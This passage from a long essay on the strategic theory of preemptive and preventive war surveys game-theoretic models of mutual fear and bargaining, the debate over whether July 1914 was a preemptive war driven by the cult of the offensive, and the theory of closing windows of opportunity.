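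When greedy leaders are rare enough, this raises the chance of peace from zero to almost one. They must be very rare, however. Solving the model's equations for *c̄* = 1 and *d* = 1.1, where war is certain without talk, gives a 58% chance of peace if one leader in a hundred is greedy, 82% if it is one in a thousand and 93% if it is one in ten thousand. In the middle case, about 8.5% of leaders say "Dove" and then attack, nearly all of them out of fear, since only 0.1% are greedy. These figures are for the most peaceful equilibrium of this kind. The two sides can also ignore each other's messages, in which case they fight as before.

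Baliga and Sjöström noted two limits on their result. If the danger comes from faulty warning systems, as in Schelling's second model, talking about motives cannot remove it. If leaders see a large advantage in striking first, the result doesn't apply to decisions to start a war, because too many of them would strike an opponent they knew to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström's example of an insincere dove is Hitler. In 1935 Britain worried that it could not judge his true strength, but it signed a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Hitler did not intend to respect the treaties he signed.

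A leader can show peaceful motives more convincingly by leaving himself unable to attack than by talking. In *Causes of War*, a survey of these models, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) let each leader decide whether to mobilise before deciding whether to attack, and only a mobilised leader can attack. If greedy leaders are not too common, the most peace-loving leaders stay unmobilised and accept the risk of disaster, and any opponent who isn't greedy then leaves them alone. But leaders who are only slightly less peace-loving do mobilise. When two of them face each other, each takes the other's mobilisation as a sign that he is not very reluctant to attack, and they fight.

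### How an extremist can make both sides attack

Talk can also make matters worse. Baliga and Sjöström added an extremist in country A who benefits from his own country's aggression and knows how reluctant his leader is. Before the leaders choose, he either provokes country B publicly or keeps quiet. Their example of a provocation is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which they say helped spark the Second Intifada. The extremist deceives nobody about who he is or what he wants, unlike the malicious outsider in Schelling's story of the two watchmen.

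The extremist provokes only when A's leader is a waverer who would otherwise wait. Country B's leader knows this, so he takes a provocation to mean that A is about to attack. He then attacks too, unless he is the type who never attacks. A's leader expects this and attacks. Neither leader can safely ignore the extremist, because the other will act on the provocation.

The extremist's silence is harmful too. He also keeps quiet when his leader is going to attack anyway, because a provocation would then only put B on its guard. His silence therefore does not reassure B, which knows that it is not facing one of the harmless waverers. In the earlier case with *d* = 0.8, each side attacked with a probability of 20%. With the extremist present, the probability rises to about 65% for his own country and 54% for the other.

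That is a very large effect for someone who only speaks. It depends on him knowing his leader's mind exactly and on everyone knowing that he does, which must be rare. But a weaker version is easy to believe. Provocation works on people who trust each other's intentions in quiet times but doubt that the other side will stay calm under pressure.

### More weapons, and better shields

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model two groups whose leaders know almost everything about each other. In every period, each group decides whether to keep the peace or attack, and each receives a very accurate but slightly imperfect private estimate of what peace is currently worth.

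This small disagreement has a large effect. Suppose a leader's estimate is just low enough that he is on the verge of attacking. The other leader's estimate is about as likely to be slightly lower as slightly higher, so the first leader sees about a 50 percent chance that the other will attack. If he isn't willing to wait at those odds, he attacks, and leaders with slightly higher estimates then have the same reason to attack. Peace between equals therefore survives only if each side would keep waiting until it thought an attack more likely than not. In Schelling's original payoff table, waiting and attacking were equally good when the chance of an attack was exactly one half, so that case is borderline. When he made surprise attack more effective, the break-even chance was one in ten, and peace would collapse even though both sides prefer it and know each other's situation almost perfectly.

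Peace survives if a side would lose more by attacking a peaceful opponent than it would gain by attacking an opponent who is also attacking. The loss is the value of lasting peace minus the value of striking first, and the gain is the value of simultaneous war minus the value of being struck first. If the two sides could coordinate perfectly, peace would only require the loss to be positive.

More weapons on both sides make every kind of war worse, so they always increase the sacrifice. But they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack most, which would increase the gain from striking first. The invented figures below, with peace worth 1, show how the balance between these two effects can shift one way and then back.

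| Weapons on both sides | Strike first | Both strike | Struck first | Sacrifice | Gain | Does peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | No |
| Very destructive | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | Yes |

Chassang and Padró i Miquel offered this as a reason why nuclear weapons may have kept the superpowers from fighting each other directly, while semi-automatic rifles seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The explanation works for nuclear weapons only if the victim can fire back, which is also Schelling's case for second-strike forces. In the version of the model with specific formulas, if a surprise attack disables all of the victim's weapons, adding weapons on both sides never makes peace easier to keep than when both had almost none.

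Unequal strength can help peace in this model, whereas it could only hurt if coordination were perfect. A much stronger side has little to fear from being surprised, and a much weaker one gains little by striking first, so neither has much reason to preempt. The weaker side must still keep enough weapons to make robbing it unattractive. Peacekeepers who arrive late can also help by limiting what a surprised group could lose, but mainly in wars where the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse.

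Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, showed that a purely defensive weapon, such as a missile shield, can make peace either more or less likely when one of two equal countries acquires it. The shield reduces the harm from a surprise attack, so its owner is less afraid of being struck first. But it also protects the owner from retaliation if the owner strikes first, and the fear of retaliation had helped keep it peaceful.

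The reassurance applies only to the opening of a war, when surprise matters, while the protection from retaliation lasts as long as the war does. So the more a country cares about the future, the more likely the shield is to destabilise. Suppose that being surprised leaves a country 0.5 worse off in the first period than fighting from the start, and that the shield gives its owner 0.1 in every period of ordinary war and takes 0.1 from an attacker. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the shield favours peace as long as it reduces a surprised owner's loss by more than 0.12. If each counts 90% as much, it would have to reduce that loss by 1.08, more than twice the original 0.5 disadvantage.

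An ally who helps only if the country is attacked first does not create this problem, because such an ally helps a victim but not an aggressor. But the ally has to be able to tell who started the war, and each side could plausibly blame the other.

### When the threat of attack makes a leader back down

All of these results assume that actions are *strategic complements*, meaning that the more likely one side is to attack, the more the other wants to attack. Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* when the reverse is true, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. A driver who thinks the other will keep going has a strong reason to swerve.

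Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, asked which of the two situations a pair of rivals is in. Two countries each hold half of a disputed territory, and either can send troops to occupy more of it. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and the first mover has better odds in a fight. If both do, they are committed to incompatible claims and go to war.

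A higher chance that the rival will move makes waiting worse, because a country caught waiting must give up land or fight at a disadvantage. It also makes moving worse, because moving is then likelier to end in war. The first effect outweighs the second, making actions complements, only if moving first brings a large advantage, war does fairly little damage, and countries care more about keeping what they have than about gaining the same amount. For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and a country's benefit rises with the square root of its share. If war does more than about 0.21 of damage to each side, actions are substitutes however large the advantage of moving first. If the damage is 0.1, they are complements only when moving first raises the chance of victory from 50% to at least about 79%.

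On this view, the Cold War was mostly a series of games of chicken, in which deterrence works and looking weak is dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström added that a powerful missile defence might make war so much less damaging that the game would become a stag hunt, where reassurance works better. They also noted that their result assumes a country can avoid war by conceding. If a surprise attack would mean war whatever the victim does, actions can still be complements even when war is very damaging. Schelling's householder is in this position, because conceding can't help him once the burglar fires.

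### Bargains that both sides prefer to war

Political scientists who study bargaining object more generally that war destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should be some settlement both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called the set of such settlements the *bargaining range* and asked what could stop rational governments from finding one.

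Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and war would do 15 worth of damage to each. If striking first gives no advantage, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50 − 15 = 35 from war. Each would therefore accept any division that gives it at least 35, so they could settle anywhere from 35–65 to 65–35. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 60%, an attacker expects 60 − 15 = 45, and each country must receive at least 45. The range shrinks from 30 points to 10, but a settlement is still possible. If striking first raised the chance of winning to 70%, each country would demand at least 55, and no division could satisfy both because their demands would add up to 110.

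A first-strike advantage therefore rules out a settlement only if it exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. In the last case, a country wins 70% of the time if it strikes first and 30% if it is struck first, a difference worth 40, which is more than the combined costs of 30. *Preemptive War*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, gives the same rule and adds that preemptive wars should be rare because the advantage rarely gets that large. According to the course notes *Bargaining (Week 3 & 4)*, Fearon himself conjectures that first-strike advantages usually matter because they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept. In the example, a government that aims for an even split but misjudges its opponent by six points is still inside the wider range but outside the narrower one.

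This is a strong argument against treating every first-strike advantage as a likely cause of war, but it doesn't remove the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In the middle case, if the two countries agree on an even split, peace is worth 50 to each, striking first 45, a simultaneous attack 35 and being struck first 25. These payoffs have the same order as in Schelling's stag hunt. Either country should still attack if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so. Fearon's condition ensures that a country content with the settlement has no *greedy* motive to attack, but the country may still attack out of fear. If the two also have slightly different private estimates of what peace is worth, the stricter condition of Chassang and Padró i Miquel applies. In this example, it allows a side to gain at most 7.5 points by striking first instead of simultaneously, while Fearon's allows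 15.

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2024 version of the fear chain, the greedy leaders who start it can exist only if the first-strike advantage exceeds the cost of war, which is Fearon's condition applied to the least reluctant leaders. Their model adds that a few such leaders can be enough to make all the others attack, even if any two of the others could have reached a settlement. Talking can help leaders avoid war in their model but not in Fearon's, where one state grabs territory and the other decides whether to resist. The second state always gains by sounding tougher than it is, so the first learns nothing from a costless announcement. Talk is useful in the fear chain because some leaders want to match the other's action, which no leader in Fearon's model wants to do.

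Robert Powell raised a separate objection that applies to nuclear crises. The usual argument about crisis stability is that striking first is better than being struck, so when war seems likely enough, a first strike looks like the least bad option, even though the enemy's retaliation will be terrible. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games in which striking first is better than being struck but nobody ever attacks, and identified four general conditions that guarantee this outcome.

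An example shows why the second step is hard to reach. Suppose a country loses 10 if it strikes first in a nuclear war, 11 if it is struck first, and 1 if it gives way in the dispute. If it gives way and the enemy attacks anyway with probability *p*, its expected loss is 1 + 10*p*, so striking first is better only if *p* is above 0.9. The country would need to be nearly certain that the enemy would attack even after getting what it wanted, and a calculating enemy facing the same losses has no reason to do that. Conceding the dispute would not stop an attack caused by madness or a false alarm, but a 90% chance of such an attack is hard to imagine outside a crisis in which the warning systems already report one.

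Whether fear alone can start a war depends partly on whether a frightened side has any choice besides attacking and waiting to be attacked, how sure each side is of the other's motives, and whether a settlement can take effect before anyone strikes. Powell (2006) grouped first-strike advantages with other *commitment problems*, in which a sudden change in power gives one side a reason to break the deal it has just made. Baliga and Sjöström found that, in the fear chain, a mediator could prevent war entirely by proposing a treaty that sets an equal division and binds both sides once both have signed. Even greedy leaders would sign, because if anyone refuses, everyone attacks. But if a government can launch a surprise attack before the two sides can conclude the treaty, they may fight even though both would have signed it.

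## The crisis of July 1914 and the cult of the offensive

The First World War is the example strategists most often cite of a war that began from mutual fear. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German support, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on it five days later. Russia prepared to defend Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and its ally France. Britain entered the war on 4 August, after German troops had invaded Belgium, so five great powers were at war twelve days after the ultimatum.

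The continental armies kept only part of their strength in uniform. Before they could fight a major war they had to *mobilise*, which meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by rail. This multiplied an army's strength in about two weeks. A government that mobilised first therefore had a temporary lead in numbers, which it could use to defend itself as well as to attack. Attacking first offered a different advantage, because it might catch the enemy unprepared. A state that has no wish to attack may still be desperate to mobilise first, so a rush to mobilise isn't enough to show that a state was rushing to strike.

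### Why soldiers put their faith in attack

By 1914 repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire had made crossing open ground far more dangerous, and railways let defenders bring up reserves quickly. Many Europeans nevertheless believed that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) collects their statements. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared in 1912 that his army knew no law but the offensive, and his memoirs later described a "cult" of the offensive. Some Belgian officers wanted their small country to attack so that nobody would ignore it.

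The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a mathematical proof that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000.

Foch's calculation leaves out the protection a trench gives the defenders. Suppose one bullet in a hundred hits a man in the open, one in a thousand hits a man under cover (these rates are invented), and the attackers need ten minutes to reach the enemy line. At one shot a minute, the attackers lose about 100 of their 2,000 men on the way. At ten shots a minute, their surplus of bullets is ten times larger, as Foch said it would be, but they lose about 900 men, nearly half their force, while the defenders lose about 150.

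Some supporters of the offensive had better reasons for it. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi accepted that defence was stronger on the battlefield but still thought that the side on the offensive had the advantage in the war as a whole. According to The National Interest's *The Great War*, professional soldiers had studied the Russo-Japanese War and knew what modern weapons could do. They also thought that no economy could bear a long war between armies of millions, and that few countries could win one. On this account, the generals attacked because they believed a war had to be short and that only a quick victory through attack could make it so.

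Jack Snyder, another American political scientist, argued in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) that military organisations tend to prefer offensive plans even when their country only wants to defend itself, partly because such plans make planning simpler. An attacking army can choose the time and place and draw up its railway timetables in advance, whereas a defender has to prepare for whatever the enemy might do. Doctrine can therefore make a situation unstable even if the weapons do not. In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (1984), Snyder argued that the technology of 1914 should have made Europe very stable, but that offensive doctrines left every state afraid of invasion.

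### How the belief could lead to war

A general has a strong reason to mobilise a day early if he thinks a tenth more men at the frontier would let him overrun a province, but hardly any if he thinks they would gain him a few trenches. The rest of Van Evera's argument follows from this difference. If a small lead can win a war, governments will try to get one, and they will hide their preparations because a head start is little use once the other side has noticed it. Each government then has to assume that its opponents are hiding something too, and must react within hours and on thin evidence, which leaves diplomats no time to correct a mistake.

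In the terms of Schelling's warning model, the belief in attack raises the value of surprise, and secrecy makes warning less reliable.

Van Evera thought that the same belief in the offensive made expansion look easy, allies indispensable and any future loss of strength alarming. The main example of this last effect is Germany's fear of how strong Russia would become by 1917. The belief also encouraged governments to present their opponents with faits accomplis instead of negotiating.

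Van Evera broke the incentive to move first into three parts: how secretly a side can act, how much this changes the balance of forces, and how much territory the changed balance would allow it to take or hold. If any of these is zero, there is no incentive to move first. He called a war preemptive if either side attacked or mobilised to get ahead of the other, provided that the mobilisation led to war. The usual definition is narrower and covers only attacks, so how far 1914 counts as preemptive depends largely on which definition is used.

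Leaders talked as if hours mattered. Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day's delay. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, warned Austria on 30 July that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought that Germany could safely mobilise two or three days after Russia because it would still finish sooner.

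Van Evera compared these fears with the time it took Berlin to discover its opponents' secret measures.

| Measure | Orders went out | Berlin found out |
|---|---|---|
| Russian preparatory measures | Between 4 p.m. on 25 July and 3.26 a.m. on 26 July | First reports early on 26 July; firm conclusion at 4 p.m. on 27 July |
| French preparatory measures | From 25 July, with additions on the next two days | Probably about two days behind |
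| Russian general mobilisation | 6 p.m. on 30 July | Rumours late that night; confirmation at 11.45 a.m. on 31 July |

He estimated that a state could gain at most two to four days by mobilising before an opponent who was about to do so, allowing a day or two for the opponent to decide on its response. At Joffre's rate, a delay of that length would lose France between 20 and 48 miles of territory. The leaders were therefore worried about delays as long as those that secrecy could cause, though this doesn't show whether such delays could decide a war.

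### From 23 July to 4 August

The motive for the Austrian ultimatum was preventive. Count Berchtold, the foreign minister, feared that Serbia would attack in two or three years, under conditions much worse for Austria, not that it was about to attack. German leaders hoped that Austria would crush Serbia before anyone could intervene, and a German diplomat explained that Austria's declaration of war on 28 July was meant to forestall mediation. They succeeded in surprising the other governments. On 6 July the head of the British foreign office's permanent staff had written that the office had no urgent question to deal with in the rest of Europe.

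Russia began secret preparatory measures on 25 and 26 July. Its leaders knew the terms of the ultimatum and feared that Austria would destroy Serbia. Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, saw the Serbian and Bulgarian armies as a barrier between Germany and the Black Sea. Russia's leaders seem to have acted more to protect an ally than out of fear of an immediate attack, although the secrecy suggests that they also wanted a head start.

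France began its own preparations on 25 July, also in secret. Joffre believed that Germany could call up many of its reservists quietly. On 28 July he received a week-old telegram from the French ambassador in Berlin about German preliminary measures, and concluded that the Germans had been preparing unseen for at least seven days, which exaggerated what they had done. This looks like a false alarm of the kind in Schelling's model, except that the French responded by preparing instead of attacking. The telegram cannot explain why they began preparing, since they had started three days before it arrived.

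On 28 July Russia announced that it would mobilise against Austria alone, and it gave the order the next day. Sazonov wanted to show that Russia would fight for Serbia, to offset Austria's mobilisation, and to avoid surprise in Galicia, the Austrian province bordering Russia. The fear of being second was real, since during a crisis in 1912 the Russian army had been horrified to learn that Austria had mobilised there without its knowledge. But a government trying to gain an advantage by surprise does not usually announce its mobilisation in advance, so the main purpose was probably to put pressure on Austria.

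Russian generals then told their civilian superiors that no plan for a partial mobilisation existed, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways and make it impossible to mobilise against Germany later. Van Evera suspected them of exaggerating. The generals expected Germany to enter any war between Russia and Austria, and they may have neglected to plan a partial mobilisation because they did not want the civilians to be able to order it.

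The Russian general mobilisation of 30 July is the best example of reciprocal fear in the crisis. General Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, later said the Russians had known that Germany wanted war before Russia finished rearming. Mobilising against Austria alone would have left the German frontier open. Sazonov, the foreign minister, also feared that Germany would use any delay to complete its preparations in secret, and he apparently thought Russia could keep its own mobilisation secret. It was no longer secret by the next morning, when the German ambassador came to the foreign ministry with one of the red posters calling up reservists.

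Russian leaders were thus trying to avoid moving second against an enemy they expected to fight. But Russia mobilised without attacking, and the German attack it feared was itself supposed to be preventive. Much of the evidence also comes from the later recollections of men who had reason to defend what they had done. Van Evera did find some support in records from the time. The French ambassador reported that Russia was proceeding in secret, and the Russian foreign ministry, in its record for 29 July, asked whether German diplomacy was a trick to gain time.

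Berlin confirmed the Russian mobilisation shortly before noon on 31 July and began preliminary mobilisation at one o'clock. Germany then demanded that Russia stop mobilising, without explaining that its own mobilisation would mean starting a war. On 1 August Germany ordered full mobilisation, declared war on Russia and sent troops into Luxembourg.

German leaders saw a strong advantage in striking first, but they mainly feared losing time, not a Russian attack within hours. Their army could assemble faster than the Russian one but would eventually be outnumbered, so it had to win before the Russians were ready. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, gave this reason for acting fast. It resembles the reasoning for preventive war, with a horizon of weeks instead of years. Germany seems to have decided to attack when it learned of Russia's *partial* mobilisation, before it knew of the general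 one. Van Evera inferred that the Russian decision of 30 July was sufficient but not necessary to cause war.

There is also some awkward evidence that the Germans were willing to let Russia mobilise first. On 27 July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said that Germany must appear to have been forced into war, and Admiral von Müller summarised its policy as waiting quietly for Russia to put itself in the wrong. German leaders hoped this would keep Britain neutral and win over their own public. France also delayed its full mobilisation until Germany had issued ultimatums. These governments valued a head start of a day or two, but they cared more about being able to blame someone else.

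### The Schlieffen plan and Liège

Germany's war plan is named after Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of staff before Moltke. It called for a quick victory over France, by way of Belgium, and then an offensive against Russia. Van Evera thought the plan was sensible if one accepted its assumptions. The planners expected France to attack as soon as Germany was fighting Russia. They thought they could defeat France faster, because its armies were easier to reach, and that British troops would arrive too late to matter. Since Germany's lead in mobilisation would soon disappear, waiting on the defensive seemed more dangerous than attacking.

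The route to France ran through the Belgian fortress city of Liège, which controlled a railway junction. Moltke wrote before the war that the advance would hardly be possible without it. German troops had to capture its bridges and tunnels before the Belgians could blow them up or prepare their defences. Special units of the standing army were therefore to attack immediately, long before the rest of the army finished mobilising.

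This was a real advantage in striking first, but it was not reciprocal, because nobody in Berlin thought Belgium was about to invade Germany. Van Evera counted the attack as preemptive because it was meant to forestall Belgian preparations. On the narrower definition, it was a surprise attack on a country that had threatened no one. Germany's official reason for attacking France is closer to preemption. Germany said it could not let the French choose when to attack from behind while it was fighting Russia.

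The German plan to attack Liège still made the crisis more dangerous, because it removed the interval between mobilising and fighting. Russia could assemble an army and then negotiate, but the German plan allowed no pause. The army kept the planned attack so secret that Bethmann Hollweg, and possibly even the Kaiser, did not know about it. British leaders didn't realise that they had to stop Russia from mobilising to preserve peace, so they spent the last days of July on proposals that assumed there would still be time after Russia mobilised.

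Schelling's gunmen can see each other's revolvers, but in 1914 the most dangerous threshold in Europe was hidden from the governments that might cross it. The Russians might have hesitated if they had known about a German rule such as "if you mobilise, we must attack at once". But the Germans could not fully explain the rule without giving away the surprise it depended on.

Britain declared war on 4 August because it could not safely let Germany dominate the other side of the Channel, and the invasion of Belgium led a divided country to decide quickly. Fear of a first strike played little part in the decision.

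Van Evera concluded that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure", which is more careful than many later summaries of his argument. The day-by-day record roughly supports this modest conclusion. Fear of being second explains Russia's general mobilisation well and France's preparations partly, but it explains Austria's ultimatum and Britain's entry poorly. Germany hurried because its plan gave an advantage to the first attacker.

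### Did the alliances require offensive plans?

The political scientist Scott Sagan agreed that plans for rapid offensives had left diplomats too little time, but in *1914 Revisited*, Sagan (1986) disputed that the plans were irrational or mainly served the armies' interests. A country that has promised to defend an exposed ally may need to be able to attack. If France had only guarded its own frontier, Germany could have sent most of its army against Russia and dealt with France later. France therefore needed an offensive to draw German troops west, and Russia needed one to help France. Germany also could not rescue Austria-Hungary by only defending its own border.

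The strength of this argument depends on how large an advantage the defender has. Suppose Germany has eight armies and Russia has five, and France is certain not to attack. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, Germany can defeat Russia, so France has to threaten an attack to save its ally. If the attacker needs twice the defender's strength, Germany would need ten armies, so Russia can hold out without French help.

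Van Evera's earlier article contained this reply. He thought that the allies stayed together because they believed conquest was easy. The British ambassador in Paris reported that the French could not stand aside, since Germany might defeat Russia and then turn on them. Winston Churchill recalled that the members of the Entente, the grouping of France, Russia and Britain, did not dare to separate. If the French and British had trusted their own defences more, they could have threatened to abandon a reckless Russia.

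The reply is less convincing for weak allies, because a large country may eventually wear down a small one even if defence is strong. Russia therefore had reason to doubt that Serbia could survive alone. Serbia repelled the Austrian invasions of 1914, but it fell the next year when German and Bulgarian armies joined the attack. Sagan's objection explains why some offensive capability made sense, but it does less to justify plans that required Germany to invade Belgium and France because of a dispute in the Balkans.

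Alliance commitments also made the danger harder to remove. A government that gives up its ability to attack may reassure its enemy but alarm its ally. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, faced a version of this problem in 1914. He felt unable to ask Russia to take only defensive measures, because the Russian war plan contained no purely defensive preparations.

### Did the leaders lose control?

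The historian A. J. P. Taylor called 1914 a "war by timetable", in which military schedules overwhelmed the politicians. Marc Trachtenberg doubts this. In the exchange *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he argued that the continental governments had given remarkably little thought to what a settlement might contain. If so, the timetables did not destroy an agreement that diplomats were about to reach.

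Trachtenberg also thought it a mistake to treat the military danger and the diplomacy as separate. The growing risk of war might have pushed the two sides to compromise, so each had a reason to wait for the other to give way. Germany may therefore have shown interest in a settlement only late because it was bargaining hard, not because it had already chosen war. He stressed that the Germans were reacting to Russian moves, which the Russians and French had tried to conceal.

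Van Evera took this concealment as a sign that the leaders wanted a head start, while Trachtenberg took it as a sign that they knew how great a risk they were taking. Both can be true, but the better the leaders understood the risk, the less their decisions look like blunders. Van Evera thought the Russians did not realise that German mobilisation meant war, but he also quoted Yanushkevich's statement that they thought war with Germany inevitable. If they already expected to fight, knowing the details of the German plan might not have stopped them.

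The political scientist Dale Copeland objected that Trachtenberg had paid too little attention to what each government wanted most. He argued that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, because this might be its last good chance to fight Russia. He also argued that Russia and France preferred peace, and mobilised because they correctly believed that Germany was about to start a war. If so, the order of the mobilisations, which historians have studied at length, would matter very little.

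This is the most serious objection to treating July 1914 as a case of reciprocal fear, because reciprocal fear requires both sides to prefer peace to any war. If Copeland is right, the crisis was closer to Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a peaceful leader attacks, or at least prepares to, because his opponent may be greedy. Van Evera himself conceded much of this. He thought that German leaders probably preferred peace to a *world* war that included Britain, but that they preferred a continental war against France and Russia to peace, as long as Austria took part and the German public thought the war just.

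German leaders may have wanted that continental war because they feared for their future security. Stephen Schuker, the historian in the same exchange, doubted that the fear was reasonable, because Germany had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Jervis found it more plausible. Either way, German leaders mostly feared what Russia could do in 1917, rather than an imminent attack.

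### Did German leaders expect a long war?

In *The New History of World War I* (2007), the political scientist Keir Lieber rejected the cult of the offensive as an explanation almost entirely, at least for Germany. Drawing on newer archival work, he argued that German leaders understood modern weapons, expected a long and bloody war, and accepted that prospect because they wanted to dominate Europe. In his account, they kept control of events, and fear of an enemy first strike was not their reason for attacking.

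Lieber also denied that Germany had a bold blueprint for a quick victory. The historian Terence Zuber had already attacked the traditional account of the Schlieffen plan in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*. He pointed out that Schlieffen wrote the famous document only after he retired, and that it assumed a war on one front against a defensive France. In 1914 Germany faced attacks on two fronts. Zuber's thesis started a long dispute. Annika Mombauer, Robert Foley and Gerhard Gross later found both strengths and weaknesses in it, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of their essays. But even if there was no single Schlieffen plan, the German army still marched through Belgium in August 1914 and needed Liège.

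The evidence on Moltke partly supports Lieber. *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, from 1914-1918-Online, describes disagreement within the German command about whether a short war was possible, and reports that Moltke became convinced the war would be long. The Kaiser told departing troops in August that they would be home before the leaves fell, though he might have said this whether or not he believed it.

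Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, explained the German plan as an attempt to avoid a war of attrition and the dilemma of fighting on two fronts. A general who thinks that a long war is likely and that Germany would lose it has an especially strong reason to try for an early victory. Lieber's evidence therefore weakens the claim that German leaders were naive optimists more than it weakens the claim that they thought the opening weeks might be decisive.

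Snyder replied to Lieber in Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Correspondence*, where they debated what the new history meant for the theory. Van Evera's evidence on Russia and France stands whichever of them is right about Germany, because Lieber's conclusion is about why German leaders went to war. Van Evera's case for preemption rested mostly on the Russian and French mobilisations and on Liège. Russian leaders could have rushed to mobilise out of fear even if Germany had calmly decided to fight.

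If Lieber is right, however, calming the Russians might not have prevented the war, because diplomats given more time by a slower Russian mobilisation would still have faced a German government that did not want a settlement. If Van Evera is right that German leaders still preferred peace to a war that included Britain, the extra days could have mattered a great deal. The Germans did try to restrain Austria after 29 July, when they realised that Britain might not stay neutral.

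### An advantage that was mostly imagined

Most of the major opening offensives failed. The French attack in Alsace-Lorraine was a costly defeat, the Germans had to retreat from the Marne in September, and the Russian invasion of East Prussia ended with the destruction of a Russian army. Four years of trench warfare followed. Van Evera thought the German invasion came as close to success as it did only because the French had also attacked instead of waiting in strong positions at the frontier.

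Moving early brought Germany some real benefits, though not the quick victory that was supposed to justify the risk. Liège fell more slowly than planned, but the Belgians had not properly defended it when the Germans arrived, and it was taken in time for the advance. Germany then held most of Belgium and part of northern France until 1918. Strong defences made this early gain harder to reverse, so a head start could be valuable even if attacking could not end the war.

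Schelling's models depend on what each side *believes* it would gain or lose, and 1914 shows that governments can be badly wrong about this. Machine guns had given the defender something like the gunman's ability to shoot back, but a general who believed they helped the attacker would still fear a first strike. Trenches and forts, or their modern equivalents, reduce that fear only if decision-makers understand how well they work.

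One war is a poor basis for estimating how much such fears raise the risk, because we can't rerun July 1914 with the same ambitions and better-informed generals. Using the case as a test is also somewhat circular. As Lieber noted, theorists took much of their thinking about security dilemmas and spirals of fear from it, so their theories should fit it fairly well.

Fearon examined a longer record in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) and judged the evidence that offensive advantages cause war to be "decidedly mixed". Major powers have avoided fighting each other since the arrival of nuclear weapons, and neighbours have fought far more often than countries without a common border. Both facts fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. Neighbours have more to quarrel about, and nuclear weapons make war terrible whoever strikes first.

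## Windows of opportunity as a motive for war

In July 1914, German leaders worried more about how strong the Russian army would be by 1917 than about how strong it was then. Political scientists call a period of relative strength that a state expects to end a *window of opportunity*. A state that goes to war because its window is closing is fighting a preventive war. But its rival can often see the same window, and then has a reason to expect an attack.

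Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, treated prevention as one of several possible motives for a war rather than as a type of war. The motive depends on how leaders perceive *relative* power, so leaders of a growing state can have it if a rival is growing faster. Levy expected it to be stronger when leaders foresee a fast and deep decline, think a later war is likely, and believe they could win now with bearable losses.

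### Why the rising side can't simply buy peace

The rising state gains by waiting, so it has good reason to offer its rival a generous deal. But it may not keep the deal once it is strong. Suppose again that two countries dispute something worth 100, and that each would lose 15 by fighting. This time striking first brings no advantage, but power is shifting. The declining country would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance in a few years.

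A war today is worth 70 − 15 = 55 to the declining country and 30 − 15 = 15 to the rising one. Both would do better with a permanent split of 60 to 40. But after the shift, the rising country could get 70 − 15 = 55 by fighting, so it would break any promise that left it with less. The declining country can therefore count on at most 45 later, so it fights today for 55.

Let *p* be the declining country's share of victory now, *q* its share later and *c* each side's cost of war. No promise can prevent the war when *p* − *c* is greater than *q* + *c*, which means that the expected shift in power, *p* − *q*, exceeds the two sides' combined costs, 2*c*. In this example, the shift is 40 and the combined costs are 30. This is the same as Fearon's condition for first-strike advantages, except that the shift comes from the passage of time instead of surprise.

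The rising country can avoid war if the shift is slow enough. Suppose the years before the shift account for 20 of the 100. The rising country could give up all 20 immediately. If it fought after the shift, it would win an average of 56 of the remaining 80 but lose 15 to the war, so it would keep any bargain that gave it at least 41. That leaves up to 59 for the declining country, which is more than the 55 it could get by fighting. If the shift is sudden, the rising country has no time to make such concessions.

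If a shift in power is smaller than the costs of war, some bargain exists that the rising country would keep. But a declining country that expects the worst possible treatment later may still prefer to fight.

### How a closing window makes suspicion more dangerous

Windows of opportunity increase the fear of surprise attack. Suppose the shift in power is smaller, and striking first raises a country's chance of winning by four percentage points. The declining country would win a war 60% of the time today and 40% later. The two countries have agreed on an even split, and the rising country has no reason to break the agreement later, because a war would then bring it only 45, compared with 50 under the split.

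| | Declining country | Rising country |
|---|---|---|
| Peace with an even split | 50 | 50 |
| Strikes first today | 49 | 29 |
| Both strike today | 45 | 25 |
| Is struck first today | 41 | 21 |

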